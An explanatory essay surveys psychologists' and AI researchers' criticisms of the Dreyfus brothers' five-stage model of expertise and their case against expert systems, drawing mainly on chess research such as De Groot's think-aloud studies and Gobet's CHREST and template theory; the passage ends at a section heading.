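# Criticisms of Stuart Dreyfus's skill model and his arguments against AI

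## What did Stuart Dreyfus claim about experts and computers?

Stuart Dreyfus is an applied mathematician who taught operations research, the use of mathematical models to guide decisions, at the University of California, Berkeley. With his brother Hubert, a philosopher at the same university, he developed a five-stage model of how adults acquire a skill. In this model, learners begin by following rules and, given talent and long experience, end by acting on intuition. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the brothers argued from this model that a computer that follows rules will not match a human expert. Psychologists have since objected to the account of expertise, and AI researchers have objected to the conclusion about computers.

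Hubert Dreyfus taught at MIT in the mid-1960s, close to some of the founders of artificial intelligence, and criticised their work using phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from first-person experience. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) made him internationally known as a critic of AI (Brey, 2001). His brother Stuart criticised his own profession instead. He wrote books on dynamic programming, a technique of mathematical optimisation, but came to believe that his colleagues' models of a manager's judgement captured only what a beginner understands. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) first set out the five-stage model, which grew out of the brothers' research for the US Air Force on how pilots learn to fly.

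Their target in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules gathered from human specialists. DENDRAL worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass spectrograph data, and MYCIN diagnosed blood diseases from test results. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who developed DENDRAL, promoted such programs in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), written with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum and McCorduck held that experts owe their skill to rules of thumb, which the programmer must draw out by questioning them. They argued that experts who cannot state their rules still have them, and compared this to tying one's shoes, where practice has "compiled" the steps so that they no longer need attention. According to the psychologist Gobet (2017), in *Three Views on Expertise*, *Mind over Machine* was written to refute the then common belief that expert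 systems would equal or outdo people.

### The five stages

Stuart Dreyfus's early solo paper, *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding* (1981), defined the stages by four mental capacities, each with a primitive and a sophisticated form. The learner upgrades one capacity at a time, which yields five levels. The learner first comes to recognise elements that only experience can teach, then treats some elements as more important than others, then takes in whole situations at once, and finally decides by intuition. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) follows a chess player and a car driver through the five stages. The chess example is more useful here because much of the later dispute concerns chess.

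The **novice** chess player learns a numerical value for each type of piece and a rule to exchange pieces whenever the captured pieces are worth more than the lost ones. These features are context-free, meaning that someone with no skill at the game can recognize them, and the rule determines the move. Following it leads to bad play, because an opponent can trap the novice every time by giving up a valuable piece for a tactical advantage.

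After seeing enough examples, the **advanced beginner** notices things that nobody can define precisely, such as a weakened king's side or a strong pawn structure. The player now follows maxims as well as rules. "Attack a weakened king's side" is a maxim because applying it requires some prior understanding of the game. The player still chooses moves by detached analysis.

By the third stage, the player recognises far too many elements to weigh them all, so the **competent** player chooses a plan. A player who decides to attack the enemy king, for example, concentrates on the pieces that defend it and ignores the weaknesses that the attack creates in his or her own position. Competent players look for rules that would tell them which plan to adopt, but situations vary in more ways than any list could cover. They must therefore choose without knowing whether they are right, which makes them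 feel responsible for the result. Stuart holds that learners need this emotional involvement to advance, and that those who retreat to the safety of rules will stay at competence. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which trainees who resisted involvement stagnated.

The **proficient** player, a master in chess terms, no longer chooses a plan but sees at once that the position calls for an attack. The brothers call this holistic recognition because the player grasps the situation as a whole without first identifying its parts. In the 1981 paper, Stuart Dreyfus guessed that the brain stores a record of each typical situation without breaking it into features, and he pointed to optical devices that used holography to match fingerprints without a list of their details. But the master still has to work out how to carry out the attack, using rules, maxims and calculation.

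The **expert** no longer needs this last piece of analysis either. A grandmaster sees both the goal and the move. Through long experience, the player has learned to divide positions that once looked alike into smaller classes, each with its own response. Stuart repeats an estimate that a strong player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position. He also points out that excellent players can move every five to ten seconds with no serious loss of quality, which leaves little time for comparing alternatives. Likewise, an expert driver who takes an off-ramp too fast lifts off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without consulting a rule about speed or road surface.

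### Two kinds of rationality

The brothers summed up this fifth stage in the most disputed sentence of *Mind over Machine*: as long as nothing unusual is happening, experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions" but simply do what usually succeeds. Critics tend to quote the middle of the sentence. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), replying to one of them in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, insist on the opening condition. Stuart did not always put the point so carefully. At the end of his 2004 article, he wrote that "normally an expert does not calculate" and, two sentences later, that the expert "does not even think", although he made an exception for experts in unfamiliar situations.

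The book's account of what experts do in unusual or high-stakes situations depends on the concept of *calculative rationality*, which means reaching a decision by breaking a situation into parts and combining them by rule. The first three stages all rely on it, and the brothers used "rational" in this narrow sense. Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, quotes the book: "Competent performance is rational; proficiency is transitional; experts act arationally." "Arationally" here means without conscious analysis into parts, not irrationally. The brothers wrote that an expert who deliberately returns to calculative rationality will drop to the level of a competent performer at best.

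*Deliberative rationality* is an expert's reflection on an intuition before acting on it. When the outcome matters and there is time, the expert examines the intuition itself instead of breaking the decision into factors, weighting them and adding them up. Stuart had already described the procedure, without naming it, in his 1981 account of business managers. A good executive facing an important decision deliberately considers the issues that seem unimportant and asks trusted colleagues what they would do. If the situation still looks the same, the executive goes ahead. If it suddenly looks different, the executive should become less confident in the first reading and gather more information until one reading prevails.

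Chess players do work out moves and replies in advance, and the book allows for this. A master who senses an opportunity beyond what is immediately visible "puts calculation in the service of intuition", following a sequence of moves to a new position and then judging that position intuitively. The brothers accept that experts sometimes calculate, but claim that intuition is the essential part of expert play and what experts rely on most of the time.

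### The argument against expert systems

Applied to Feigenbaum's programs, the model yields a short argument, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984), in *Mindless Machines*, had already laid out for a general readership two years before the book:

1. In familiar situations experts do not act on rules. They respond to the present case because it resembles some of the thousands they have met before.
2. Rules drawn from experts therefore capture competent performance at most. An expert whom a programmer presses for rules has to go back to a beginner's way of thinking and recite rules that he or she no longer uses.
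3. An expert system has only those rules to work with. It will outdo beginners, since it applies the same rules faster and without slips, but it will fall short of the experts who supplied them.

The argument seems to depend mostly on its first step. Feigenbaum's obvious reply is that the expert's brain may be applying rules very quickly and unconsciously. Stuart admitted in 1981 that no argument in principle excludes this, but he thought there was no experimental evidence for it and found it more plausible that the brain compares whole situations. He also saw that the case against expert systems could hold without settling this question. The second step requires only that experts cannot pass their rules on to a programmer, and they cannot do so if they have no conscious access to them.

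In his 1981 paper, Stuart also argued that formal models reach competence at best. A model that contains only objective measurements will perform like a novice, he claimed, and one to which the modeller adds as many experience-based judgements as possible will perform like an advanced beginner. He limited these claims to "unstructured situations", in which no fixed set of facts defines the problem, and left tasks such as petroleum blending to mathematicians.

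The brothers cited the records of real programs as evidence that they stalled where the argument predicts. INTERNIST-I, a program for general medical diagnosis, was tested on nineteen patients for whom pathologists later confirmed forty-three diagnoses. The program missed eighteen of them, clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital missed fifteen, and a committee of medical experts missed eight. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used rules of thumb from master players and could adjust the weight it gave to each. After thirty-five years of work, Samuel said, it could beat any amateur. It once defeated a state champion, but the brothers judged that it still fell short of the masters whose rules it used. Results like these fit the brothers' explanation, though a believer in expert systems could read them as a sign that the programs needed more rules. *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, a later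 essay by the brothers, reports that Samuel himself took roughly that view, because he thought the masters did not know enough about their own mental processes.

### Three claims about machines

Readers of the Dreyfus brothers have often treated three separate claims as one:

- **(a)** Systems built on experts' stated rules cannot reach expert level.
- **(b)** Heuristic search cannot reach expert level in complex domains without intuition.
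- **(c)** No machine can reach expert level.

The claim about stated rules is the one the five-stage model directly supports, and both brothers made it many times. "No program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts," Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote in 1984. *Mind over Machine* reaches the same conclusion, and the brothers repeated it after the boom had passed, in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) and, with medicine as the main example, in *Peripheral Vision* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 2005). Stuart's solo paper of 1981 makes a broader claim, which covers any formal model of expert judgement in an unstructured situation, whether or not the modeller got the rules from interviews.

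Claim (b), that heuristic look-ahead search cannot be enough, concerns a different kind of program. Look-ahead search means working out possible moves, replies and further moves before choosing one. In heuristic search, the program uses rules of thumb to limit and judge what it examines. Such a program doesn't have to imitate experts, because its speed can make up for its lack of understanding. In *Expertise and Intuition*, the psychologists Gobet and Chassy trace the claim to the concluding chapter of *What Computers Can't Do*, which Hubert wrote alone, and to a table in the joint book. The brothers also suggest this in their 1984 essay, where they cite the chess master David Levy, who had just beaten the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz, four games to none.

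Writing alone, Stuart Dreyfus was more guarded about chess. In 1981 he wrote that programs already played it "quite well" by brute-force computation. He explained that this was possible because a list of pieces and squares describes a chess position completely, and strict rules govern every change to it. He argued that nobody should expect the same success in business, where no such list exists.

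The sweeping claim (c) has the thinnest support. Its best source is a sentence in the 1984 essay, where the brothers credit most expertise to qualities found only in people, which can "never be mimicked by a machine". Even there the word "most" holds something back, and the rest of the essay is about programs that follow rules. Elsewhere the brothers left room for other kinds of machine. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, judged that neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units, "still have a very long way to go", which is a remark about distance. They also suspected that a network would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do. In 1992 they even said that their skill model had "cried out for connectionist implementation", that is, for a neural network, although their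 hopes for such networks rose and fell over the years. Journalists were less careful. In *The Black Knight of AI*, the writer has Hubert maintaining that computers will never think *because* scientists will never find a suitable set of rules for thought. That gets from (a) to (c) in one step, and the step is valid only if every possible machine must run on rules of that kind. (*The Black Knight of AI* describes him as a man with the intensity of a crusader.)

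All of these claims depend on the account of expertise, and the support for that account is mostly informal. Gobet and Chassy observe that the book relies largely on anecdote and on appeals to the reader's own experience. In 1981 Stuart dismissed laboratory studies of people doing unfamiliar tasks as irrelevant to real-world experts, and he asked readers to accept his conclusions only if his descriptions matched their own memories of learning to drive, play chess or manage a business. He agreed that introspection is a poor guide to which rules, if any, a person has learned, but he trusted it to show whether a decision came slowly and by analysis or quickly and without it. The brothers did run one informal test, in which a chess master played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him.

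## Do experts really act without calculating?

The test with the dictated numbers is the closest *Mind over Machine* comes to an experiment. The player was an international master, one title below grandmaster, and the Dreyfus brothers reported that he "more than held his own" against a slightly weaker master. They concluded that an expert can keep up "fluid and coordinated play" without time to see problems or construct plans.

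Gobet and Chassy reply that the book gives too few details to judge the test. The brothers do not report how much stronger the master was, how he played when he had nothing to add up, or whether the strange setting also made his opponent play worse. Knowing the difference in skill could by itself reverse the conclusion. Chess players have a numerical Elo rating based on their results. If the master was rated 200 points above his opponent, the standard formula predicts that he would score about 75%. If he scored only slightly more than 50%, the adding would have hurt his play considerably.

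In the mid-1990s the psychologist Trevor Robbins and colleagues tried a similar idea under controlled conditions. *Working Memory in Chess*, Hartland's teaching summary of the work, describes the most relevant experiment. Twelve players from the Cambridge University Chess Club had three minutes to study a position and write down the best moves, knowing that one side could soon force checkmate or win an important piece. They performed a second task at the same time. Their solutions got worse when they pressed a ring of buttons in order, which occupies visual and spatial memory, or called out random letters every two seconds, which occupies the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention. Repeating the word "see-saw" every second, which blocks silent speech, did no harm. Calling out random letters impaired performance far more here than in a companion experiment, where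 twenty players only had to reconstruct a position from memory.

Adding up numbers must also take attention, so these results count against the brothers' conclusion, though less than Gobet and Chassy suggest. They speak of "large samples", but there were only twelve club players. The second tasks hurt the stronger players as much as the weaker ones, whereas the five-stage model implies that people depend less on calculation as they improve. This weakens the defence that a supporter of the model could offer, that most of these players were not yet experts and so still had to calculate. Hartland states that stronger players were less distracted, but supports this only by saying that they scored higher. Perhaps the brothers' master won by long-range judgement, which the Cambridge puzzles did not measure. Gobet and Chassy think this unlikely, because nearly every game between masters has moments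 when short, exact calculation is crucial.

### What players gain from more time

The classic evidence that masters calculate comes from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked players to think aloud while they chose a move and published the results in 1946. Every transcript from his standard experiment contains look-ahead search. Gobet writes in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that the best players arrived at promising moves much sooner than weaker experts, though they did not consider many more moves. De Groot thought that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Both sides can therefore cite De Groot, since all his experts searched but the best of them owed their advantage largely to what they saw before they began.

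Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared grandmasters' rapid games, played at under thirty seconds a move, with classical games between the same players at about three minutes a move. The rapid games came from six years of the Monaco tournament. They counted a move as a blunder if a chess program rated it at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones.

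Gobet disputes that this loss is substantial. The players had less than a sixth of the time and blundered 36.5% more often, and he would expect a larger increase if their skill depended mainly on search. In games of fifty moves, that is about one extra blunder per player every eleven games. But Gobet concedes that a count of gross errors misses the small ones, which may decide more games at this level. The count also depends on the program used. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, went through the same rapid games with a newer program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. Players can also use extra time to re-examine an intuition, as the brothers recommend, rather than to calculate more.

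A more direct approach is to compare the first move a player thinks of with the move they finally choose. Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes per position. According to *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023), the stronger players already had better first moves, but in complex positions players of all levels tended to improve on them with more thought. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8% of the variance in skill, and the quality of the final move for 15.2%. Even the first moves were probably not purely intuitive, because players in such experiments typically spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose a move.

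Results from grandmasters fit the brothers' view better. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 players and found that those below the top level chose better moves without time pressure, while the grandmasters played equally well with and without it. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 weaker players. Each had fifteen seconds to name a move, forty-five more to list alternatives, and then four minutes to calculate and decide. The players kept their first move in only 37.3% of cases, and it was not reliably better than the moves they thought of later. Players seem able to trust their first idea only at a very high level of skill, much as the five-stage model claims. The evidence is thin, however, because the earlier study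 had only about ten players in each group and Raab and colleagues used just four positions.

Chess is so complex that it is hard to measure how far ahead a player looks. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row, and found that people look further ahead as they improve. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, which borrows that study's model, puts experienced players' search depth at about five moves. This appears to be the opposite of what the Dreyfus brothers describe. They could answer that hours of playing a laboratory game do not make anyone an expert, and that their model predicts more planning as learners approach competence. The finding is also compatible with a role for intuition, since SciTechDaily reported that the players planned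 better because they recognised patterns faster and more accurately.

### What players can do in a few seconds

Gobet and Chassy accept that expert intuition exists. They cite an experiment in which a grandmaster solved nearly 50% of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. Ten seconds allows little time for search, so most of this gap must come from what the grandmaster sees. But the grandmaster still failed to solve about half of the problems in that time.

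Chassy and colleagues allowed even less time, showing 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class grandmasters. The players rated each position on a seven-point scale from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. Compared with a strong program's evaluations, the world-class players' ratings were off by 1.17 points on average and the candidate masters' by 1.58. A player's chess rating accounted for 44% of the variance in error, a large effect for such a short look. The absolute errors are less impressive. The researchers chose equally many positions for each of the seven answers, so someone who called every position equal would have been off by 1.71 on average. The candidate masters did only slightly better than that, while the world-class players' error was about a third smaller.

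The most quoted figure in this debate comes from Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*. Burns studied blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ordinary ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. This looks like support for Stuart Dreyfus's remark that excellent players can move every five to ten seconds with no serious loss of quality. It isn't, because a correlation compares players with one another and ignores any loss that they share. Five invented players make the point:

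| Player | Good moves per 100, slow game | Good moves per 100, blitz | Rank, slow game | Rank, blitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 80 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Carla | 70 | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 60 | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Eva | 50 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

The correlation between slow and blitz play in this table is exactly 0.9, and only Carla and David swap ranks. Yet everyone plays much worse at blitz, making 30 fewer good moves per 100 on average, and Anna plays blitz only as well as David plays slow games. Tournament results would not show this decline at all, because a blitz player's opponents are also short of time. Burns called search "undoubtedly important" and did not conclude otherwise from the figure.

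Simultaneous chess avoids this problem, because one player divides his time among several boards while each opponent has only one to think about. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that world champion Garry Kasparov played only slightly below his usual rating against about half a dozen grandmasters at once. This is good evidence that a great player can play well with little search. But players still calculate in fast chess. Chassy and colleagues cite Chang and Lane (2016), who analyzed five-minute games and found that stronger players search more than weaker ones and sometimes spend over a minute and a half on a single move.

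### The exchange of 2018

Stuart Dreyfus and his critics argued over this evidence in 2018. In an article on the future of expertise research, Gobet had written that, according to the brothers' theory, experts "do not carry out search nor use analytical thinking". He added that the brothers "wholly ignore" the evidence De Groot first collected. Dreyfus and Rousse called this "a complete caricature" and pointed to the book's pages on deliberative rationality.

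Dreyfus and Rousse are right about the wording of Gobet's charge. The chess master in those pages follows sequences of moves and judges where they lead, which is search by any definition. But Gobet can defend a narrower version. He answers that the brothers do deny that experts calculate in normal situations, and Stuart states this outright in his 2004 article. Dreyfus and Rousse would have had little to complain about if Gobet had included the word "normally" in his charge.

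Gobet also accuses the book of contradicting itself about situations that are not normal. In one passage the brothers write that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving", and a few pages later they say that chess masters calculate. These passages are compatible, because deliberation can include calculation without requiring it. The brothers' warning that calculative rationality "produces regression" is harder to defend, since it implies that a master who calculates should play like a merely competent player. They can reply that they define the term narrowly, as combining parts by rule, and that a master who imagines a later position and judges it as a whole is not doing that. This makes their view consistent, and De Groot's transcripts no longer count against it, but it is much weaker than the claim that "an expert does not calculate". Gobet is also right that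 the brothers never specify when an expert should calculate. Gobet and Chassy had already complained that the book does not explain how intuition guides look-ahead search.

Stuart had discussed De Groot in 1982, in the journal version of his 1981 paper on formal models. He quoted with approval De Groot's remark that a master "immediately knows" in which direction to search, but argued that the search itself mattered less. He said that looking ahead works in chess because a future position means as much to the player as the present one, and that other skilled decision-makers need not look ahead. Since strong masters still perform at expert level at ten seconds a move, he concluded that "these calculations are not crucial to performance".

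So Stuart knew the work, and "wholly ignore" is unfair to him, though it is a fairer description of the book. Dreyfus and Rousse concede that the book omits the discussion of De Groot, but they regard its passage on calculation "in the service of intuition" as a summary of that discussion. Gobet was criticizing the book and later publications, and he asks why the brothers left out results they knew. The ten-second argument does not settle the matter either, because a master's hurried moves can be expert and still be worse than those he would find with more time.

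Gobet's best point is that De Groot's players searched even in position A, which was ordinary enough to remind several of them of positions or openings they knew. The other two positions, B and C, were arguably unusual. Taken at face value, this refutes the claim that experts normally do not calculate, at least in chess. Stuart could reply that the experiment was an exception, because the players had plenty of time and a psychologist was waiting for their best move. The brothers allow that an expert deliberates "when time permits and outcomes are crucial". But that describes every serious tournament game, and Gobet observes elsewhere that players spend long minutes thinking in those, so the exception would cover most of a grandmaster's professional life. Stuart has a better reply in his remark that chess is a special case, since a driver on an off-ramp cannot look ahead as a chess player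 does. He would then have to stop using chess as a model of expertise in general.

### Stages and abstraction

Gobet and Chassy also doubt that the five stages are true stages. Psychologists find it hard to show that any ability develops in distinct steps, and the same person may be fluent in one part of a field and hesitant in another. The Dreyfus brothers accept that a person's level can vary from problem to problem. "Expert" would then describe how someone handles a type of situation, so a nurse might be an expert with heart patients and only competent with burns. This seems a sensible way to read the model, but Gobet and Chassy argue that it reduces the stages to a suggestive description and undermines one of the theory's main contributions.

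Their other objection comes from research in the early 1980s on how people solve physics problems. On their reading, learners in the five-stage model move from abstract rules towards concrete experience. The physics researchers found the reverse. Experts solved problems at a deep, abstract level, while novices stayed with concrete surface features. In the same line of research, experts solved routine problems in seconds. A physicist can apparently recognise an abstract principle at a glance. This fits the speed of intuition in Stuart's account but not the contrast between abstract beginners and concrete experts.

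### Can experts justify their moves?

In 2011 the philosopher Barbara Montero and the chess master C. D. A. Evans made another criticism, aimed mainly at Hubert. Writing alone, he had gone further than the joint book. "The enemy of expertise is thought", he wrote in 2007, and he held that a master may be unable to give a reasoned account of a move "because there is none". *Against a “Mindless” Account of Perceptual Expertise* describes how Hubert came to regard even attention and memory as disruptions of expert action. Stuart sometimes wrote similarly, but his 2018 defence depends on experts who stop and deliberate, so he could hardly accept Hubert's slogan without qualification.

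Montero and Evans hold that experts follow rules consciously and can justify what they do. Some of these rules are simple, such as "control the centre", and often conflict. Others are highly specific, such as which square suits a rook during one kind of attack in one opening. They think even a flash of intuition has reasons behind it. A player may see instantly that a sacrifice will work because the position belongs to a familiar type in which that sacrifice leads to checkmate. Montero and Evans think that masters also calculate, but as a supplement to such rules.

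Gobet (2012), in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, finds both positions too extreme. He argues that experts combine intuition with deliberate search, and that perception governs both. Recognising a pattern brings to mind moves to examine, and players recognise further patterns in each position they imagine. His template theory describes how memory stores these patterns. He also distinguishes how experts decide from how they justify their decisions afterwards. Montero and Evans have good evidence that masters can give reasons for their moves, but those reasons may not be what produced the moves.

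An experiment by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) shows that what experts say they are thinking can differ from what they are actually doing. They gave chess experts a position with a familiar solution and a better, unusual one. All the players found the familiar solution and, when asked for a better one, said they were looking for it. Recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had. This is a problem for Montero and Evans, who trust players' reports of their own thinking, and for Stuart Dreyfus, who relied on introspection to judge whether an expert had analysed a situation or simply responded to it.

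## Can stored patterns explain expert intuition?

Players' reports cannot settle how an intuition arises, so psychologists have also proposed mechanisms, written them as computer programs, and compared the programs' behaviour with the players'. Herbert Simon, a psychologist and one of the founders of AI, developed the first influential theory of this kind with William Chase in 1973. Their *chunking theory* assumes that experts have the same mental limits as beginners. Both can attend to only one thing at a time and keep only a few items in short-term memory. But experts have learned a huge number of chunks, which are familiar groups of elements that they store in memory and recognise as single units. In chess, a chunk might be a king in its corner with three pawns in front of it.

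With practice, many chunks become tied to actions. A player may learn that a certain pawn formation around the enemy king makes a bishop sacrifice worth considering. When the formation turns up again, the player thinks of the sacrifice at once. Simon thought intuition was this kind of recall, in which a player remembers a move that once took slow thought to find. He and the Dreyfus brothers agreed that intuition is fast, depends on perception and takes years to acquire, but they disagreed about whether it works on separate parts of a situation.

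Chase and Simon had a master, a good club player and a beginner copy some chess positions and rebuild others from memory after a brief look. Pauses between placing pieces showed where one chunk ended and the next began. In the memory task, the master's chunks averaged 2.5 pieces and the beginner's 1.9.

The Dreyfus brothers objected that a chess position contains several chunks, which may suggest different moves, and that Simon had not explained how the player chooses among them. Gobet and Chassy concede that the problem is even worse, because a single chunk can suggest several moves. The brothers also objected that Simon defined each chunk in isolation, whereas an expert stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole". The same pawns in front of the same king may justify an attack in one position and matter little in another. The psychologist Dennis Holding added in 1985 that such small chunks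 could hardly contain useful ideas, and that players store new information faster than the theory allows.

### From chunks to templates

In the 1990s Gobet and Simon revised the theory to deal with such problems. In their *template theory*, patterns that recur often develop into templates, which are large chunks with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. The computer program CHREST implements much of the theory. It looks at a chess position as follows (players name a square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8):

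1. A simulated eye fixates a square and takes in everything up to two squares away, at most 25 squares.
2. The program sorts the pieces it sees through a network of tests, such as whether a white pawn stands on f2. The path through the tests leads to a chunk in long-term memory.
3. A pointer to that chunk enters visual short-term memory, which has room for three. A new chunk pushes out the oldest, except that the largest stays until the program finds a larger one.
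4. The largest chunk guides the next fixation. If the network also holds a version of it with an extra pawn on f2, the eye moves to f2. If the pawn is there, the program has recognised the larger chunk.
5. If no chunk offers a lead, the eye goes to a conspicuous piece or to a part of the board it has not visited. Novices mostly look around in this way.

The fourth step matters most for intuition because it explains how experts can look straight at the important squares without following a rule about where to look.

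CHREST learns by scanning positions from master games. If a chunk is consistent with the pieces in view but lacks some of them, the program adds the missing pieces, which takes two seconds of simulated time. If the chunk conflicts with the pieces in view, the program creates a new test and a new chunk, which takes eight seconds.

Slots develop when the larger versions of a chunk have something in common. Gobet and Chassy give a simplified example in which a chunk has four larger versions. Three of them add a white pawn, on f2, e4 or d4, and the fourth adds a black bishop on e4. A white pawn recurs, so the program creates a slot for one, with those three squares as possible values. The square e4 recurs too, so it gets a slot that can hold either the pawn or the bishop. (The actual simulations set a stricter standard: the chunk must contain at least five elements, and at least three larger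 versions must share the information.)

CHREST takes only 250 milliseconds to fill an existing slot, so in a five-second look it could in principle fill up to twenty. In the same time, it could add to an existing chunk at most twice and could not create a new one. Slot filling is the theory's answer to Holding's point about speed.

### A five-second look at one position

Gobet and Chassy trace a run in which CHREST, using 100,000 chunks to represent a master's knowledge, is shown a chess position with 24 pieces for five seconds.

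| Time (seconds) | What CHREST recognises or stores |
|---|---|
| 0.24 | A template for a castled black king, with eight pieces, three of them on the wrong squares |
| 0.49 | A black bishop on c6, in one of the template's slots, and a separate chunk of two pawns |
| 1.35 | The black queen, in another slot, and a larger king's-side chunk with one of the misplaced pawns on its correct square |
| 1.49–1.61 | A white knight on e5 and a black knight on f4, both in slots |
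| 3.11 | A second template, for the white king and the pawns in front of it |

At the end, the program would put 21 of the 24 pieces on their correct squares. It would miss three at the edge of the board and put three pieces where none belong, because the first template's typical squares do not quite match this position. Strong masters recall about as much. Without the slots, the program would do much worse.

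Black's queen was threatening checkmate in this position. No single chunk in the run contained both the black queen and the white king, so it is unclear how CHREST could have detected the threat. But only one of the four human masters who saw the position for five seconds noticed it. This is a difficulty for the view that an expert takes in the situation as a whole, since a checkmate threat is surely part of the situation. Stuart Dreyfus could answer that memorising a board for a psychologist differs from playing, and four masters are too few to prove much.

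Stuart's figure of 100,000 was for types of whole position. CHREST's 100,000 chunks are mostly fragments, which can combine to describe far more positions than anyone could store whole. The brothers need to explain how a new position can resemble an old one without sharing identifiable parts with it. They can no longer rely on their early comparison with holography, which they dropped in the preface to the second edition of *Mind over Machine*.

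### Memory for real and random positions

CHREST's fixations lasted 272 milliseconds on average, against 260 for human masters. The program also covered a similar share of the board and of its important squares, which is more impressive because average duration doesn't show where the eye goes. It reproduced how much players of different strengths recall after viewing a position for one to sixty seconds, including masters' rapid improvement just after the first second.

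The later experiments also largely removed the problem of small chunks. Gobet and Clarkson (2004), in *Chunks in expert memory*, repeated Chase and Simon's tasks with a physical board and with a computer display. Players mostly recalled no more than three chunks, as template theory predicts, and masters' chunks contained up to fifteen pieces on the computer. Chase and Simon's chunks were probably small because a hand can pick up only a few pieces at a time.

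Results with random positions bear most directly on the Dreyfus view. Gobet and Simon reviewed the experiments in 1996 and found that strong players usually keep a small advantage when the pieces stand on random squares, according to the abstract in Mind Hacks' *Expertise vs Randomness* (2007). Psychologists had long believed that masters lose their advantage on such boards. CHREST has the same small advantage, because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a program with more chunks will recognise more of them.

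Memory for whole situations can't easily explain this result, because a random position resembles no situation the master has met. Gobet and Simon (2000), in *Five Seconds or Sixty*, argue that theories in which players remember a position through a high-level description fail for the same reason. A rival theory, in which experts can store almost anything in long-term memory very quickly, instead predicts too large an advantage.

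The brothers could reply that a random board is unfamiliar even to a chess master, and they allow experts to fall back on analysis in unfamiliar situations. Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk (2013), in *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess*, similarly propose that experts deliberately search for patterns on such boards instead of perceiving them normally. Gobet and Simon had themselves noticed an expert using a diagonal of three white pawns, a pattern with no meaning in chess. If this proposal is right, the random-position result is weaker evidence about ordinary expert perception than Gobet and Chassy suppose. But the result would still show that masters can use parts without a meaningful whole, and a deliberate search seems less likely when the board is visible for only a few seconds.

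Players also depend on patterns from positions they know. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (2011) cites an experiment by Bilalić and colleagues in which players remembered positions and solved problems much better in the openings they specialised in. Outside those openings, a grandmaster would perform only as well as a master. This result fits template theory well, but also the Dreyfus model, since the brothers hold that experts rely on experience of similar cases.

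### From patterns to moves

Gobet and Peter Jansen built CHUMP, a variant of CHREST, to answer the brothers' objection about choosing between moves. It has one network for patterns of pieces and another for moves, and it links the two as it processes master games. When the patterns in a position are linked to different moves, CHUMP chooses by combining the number of chunks linked to each move with the number of times that move has occurred with each pattern.

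CHUMP shows that a program can use many chunks to choose one move, and can learn the links between chunks and moves by itself. But it played weakly because it could not look ahead. It did better in positions that called for long-term judgement, which chess players typically associate with intuition, than in those that called for exact calculation. The Dreyfus brothers could still object that counting votes is calculative rationality, and that they would expect it to produce poor play. CHUMP's weak results do not settle whether recognition alone must fail, and neural networks later played better without search.

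*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (Gobet, 1997) described a model called SEARCH, in which patterns suggest moves both on the real board and in each position the player imagines. If no pattern comes to mind, the player uses general rules of thumb. The imagined board becomes less distinct as the player looks further ahead, but templates can make up for some of this loss and let the player search through types of position as well as individual moves.

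In SEARCH, knowledge affects the depth of search in two opposite ways. Chunks supply moves automatically, so the player can look further ahead, but they also supply judgements of positions, so the player can stop sooner. On balance, average depth is proportional to skill raised to a fixed power. Gobet and Chassy report that this agrees with the data on human players.

The model explains how intuition guides search, which they found missing in the Dreyfus account. However, SEARCH only calculates quantities such as depth and moves per minute from the number of chunks and templates. It does not recognize real positions as CHREST does. CHUMP does choose real moves, but Gobet no longer offers it as his model of how experts choose. Lane and Gobet (2011), in *Perception in chess and beyond*, name SEARCH as the appropriate model and describe CHREST as a model of perception and memory only. The detailed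 evidence therefore supports the theory's account of what experts see and remember. Its account of how they find good moves is plausible, but none of these programs demonstrates it by playing like a master.

### Are the patterns too literal?

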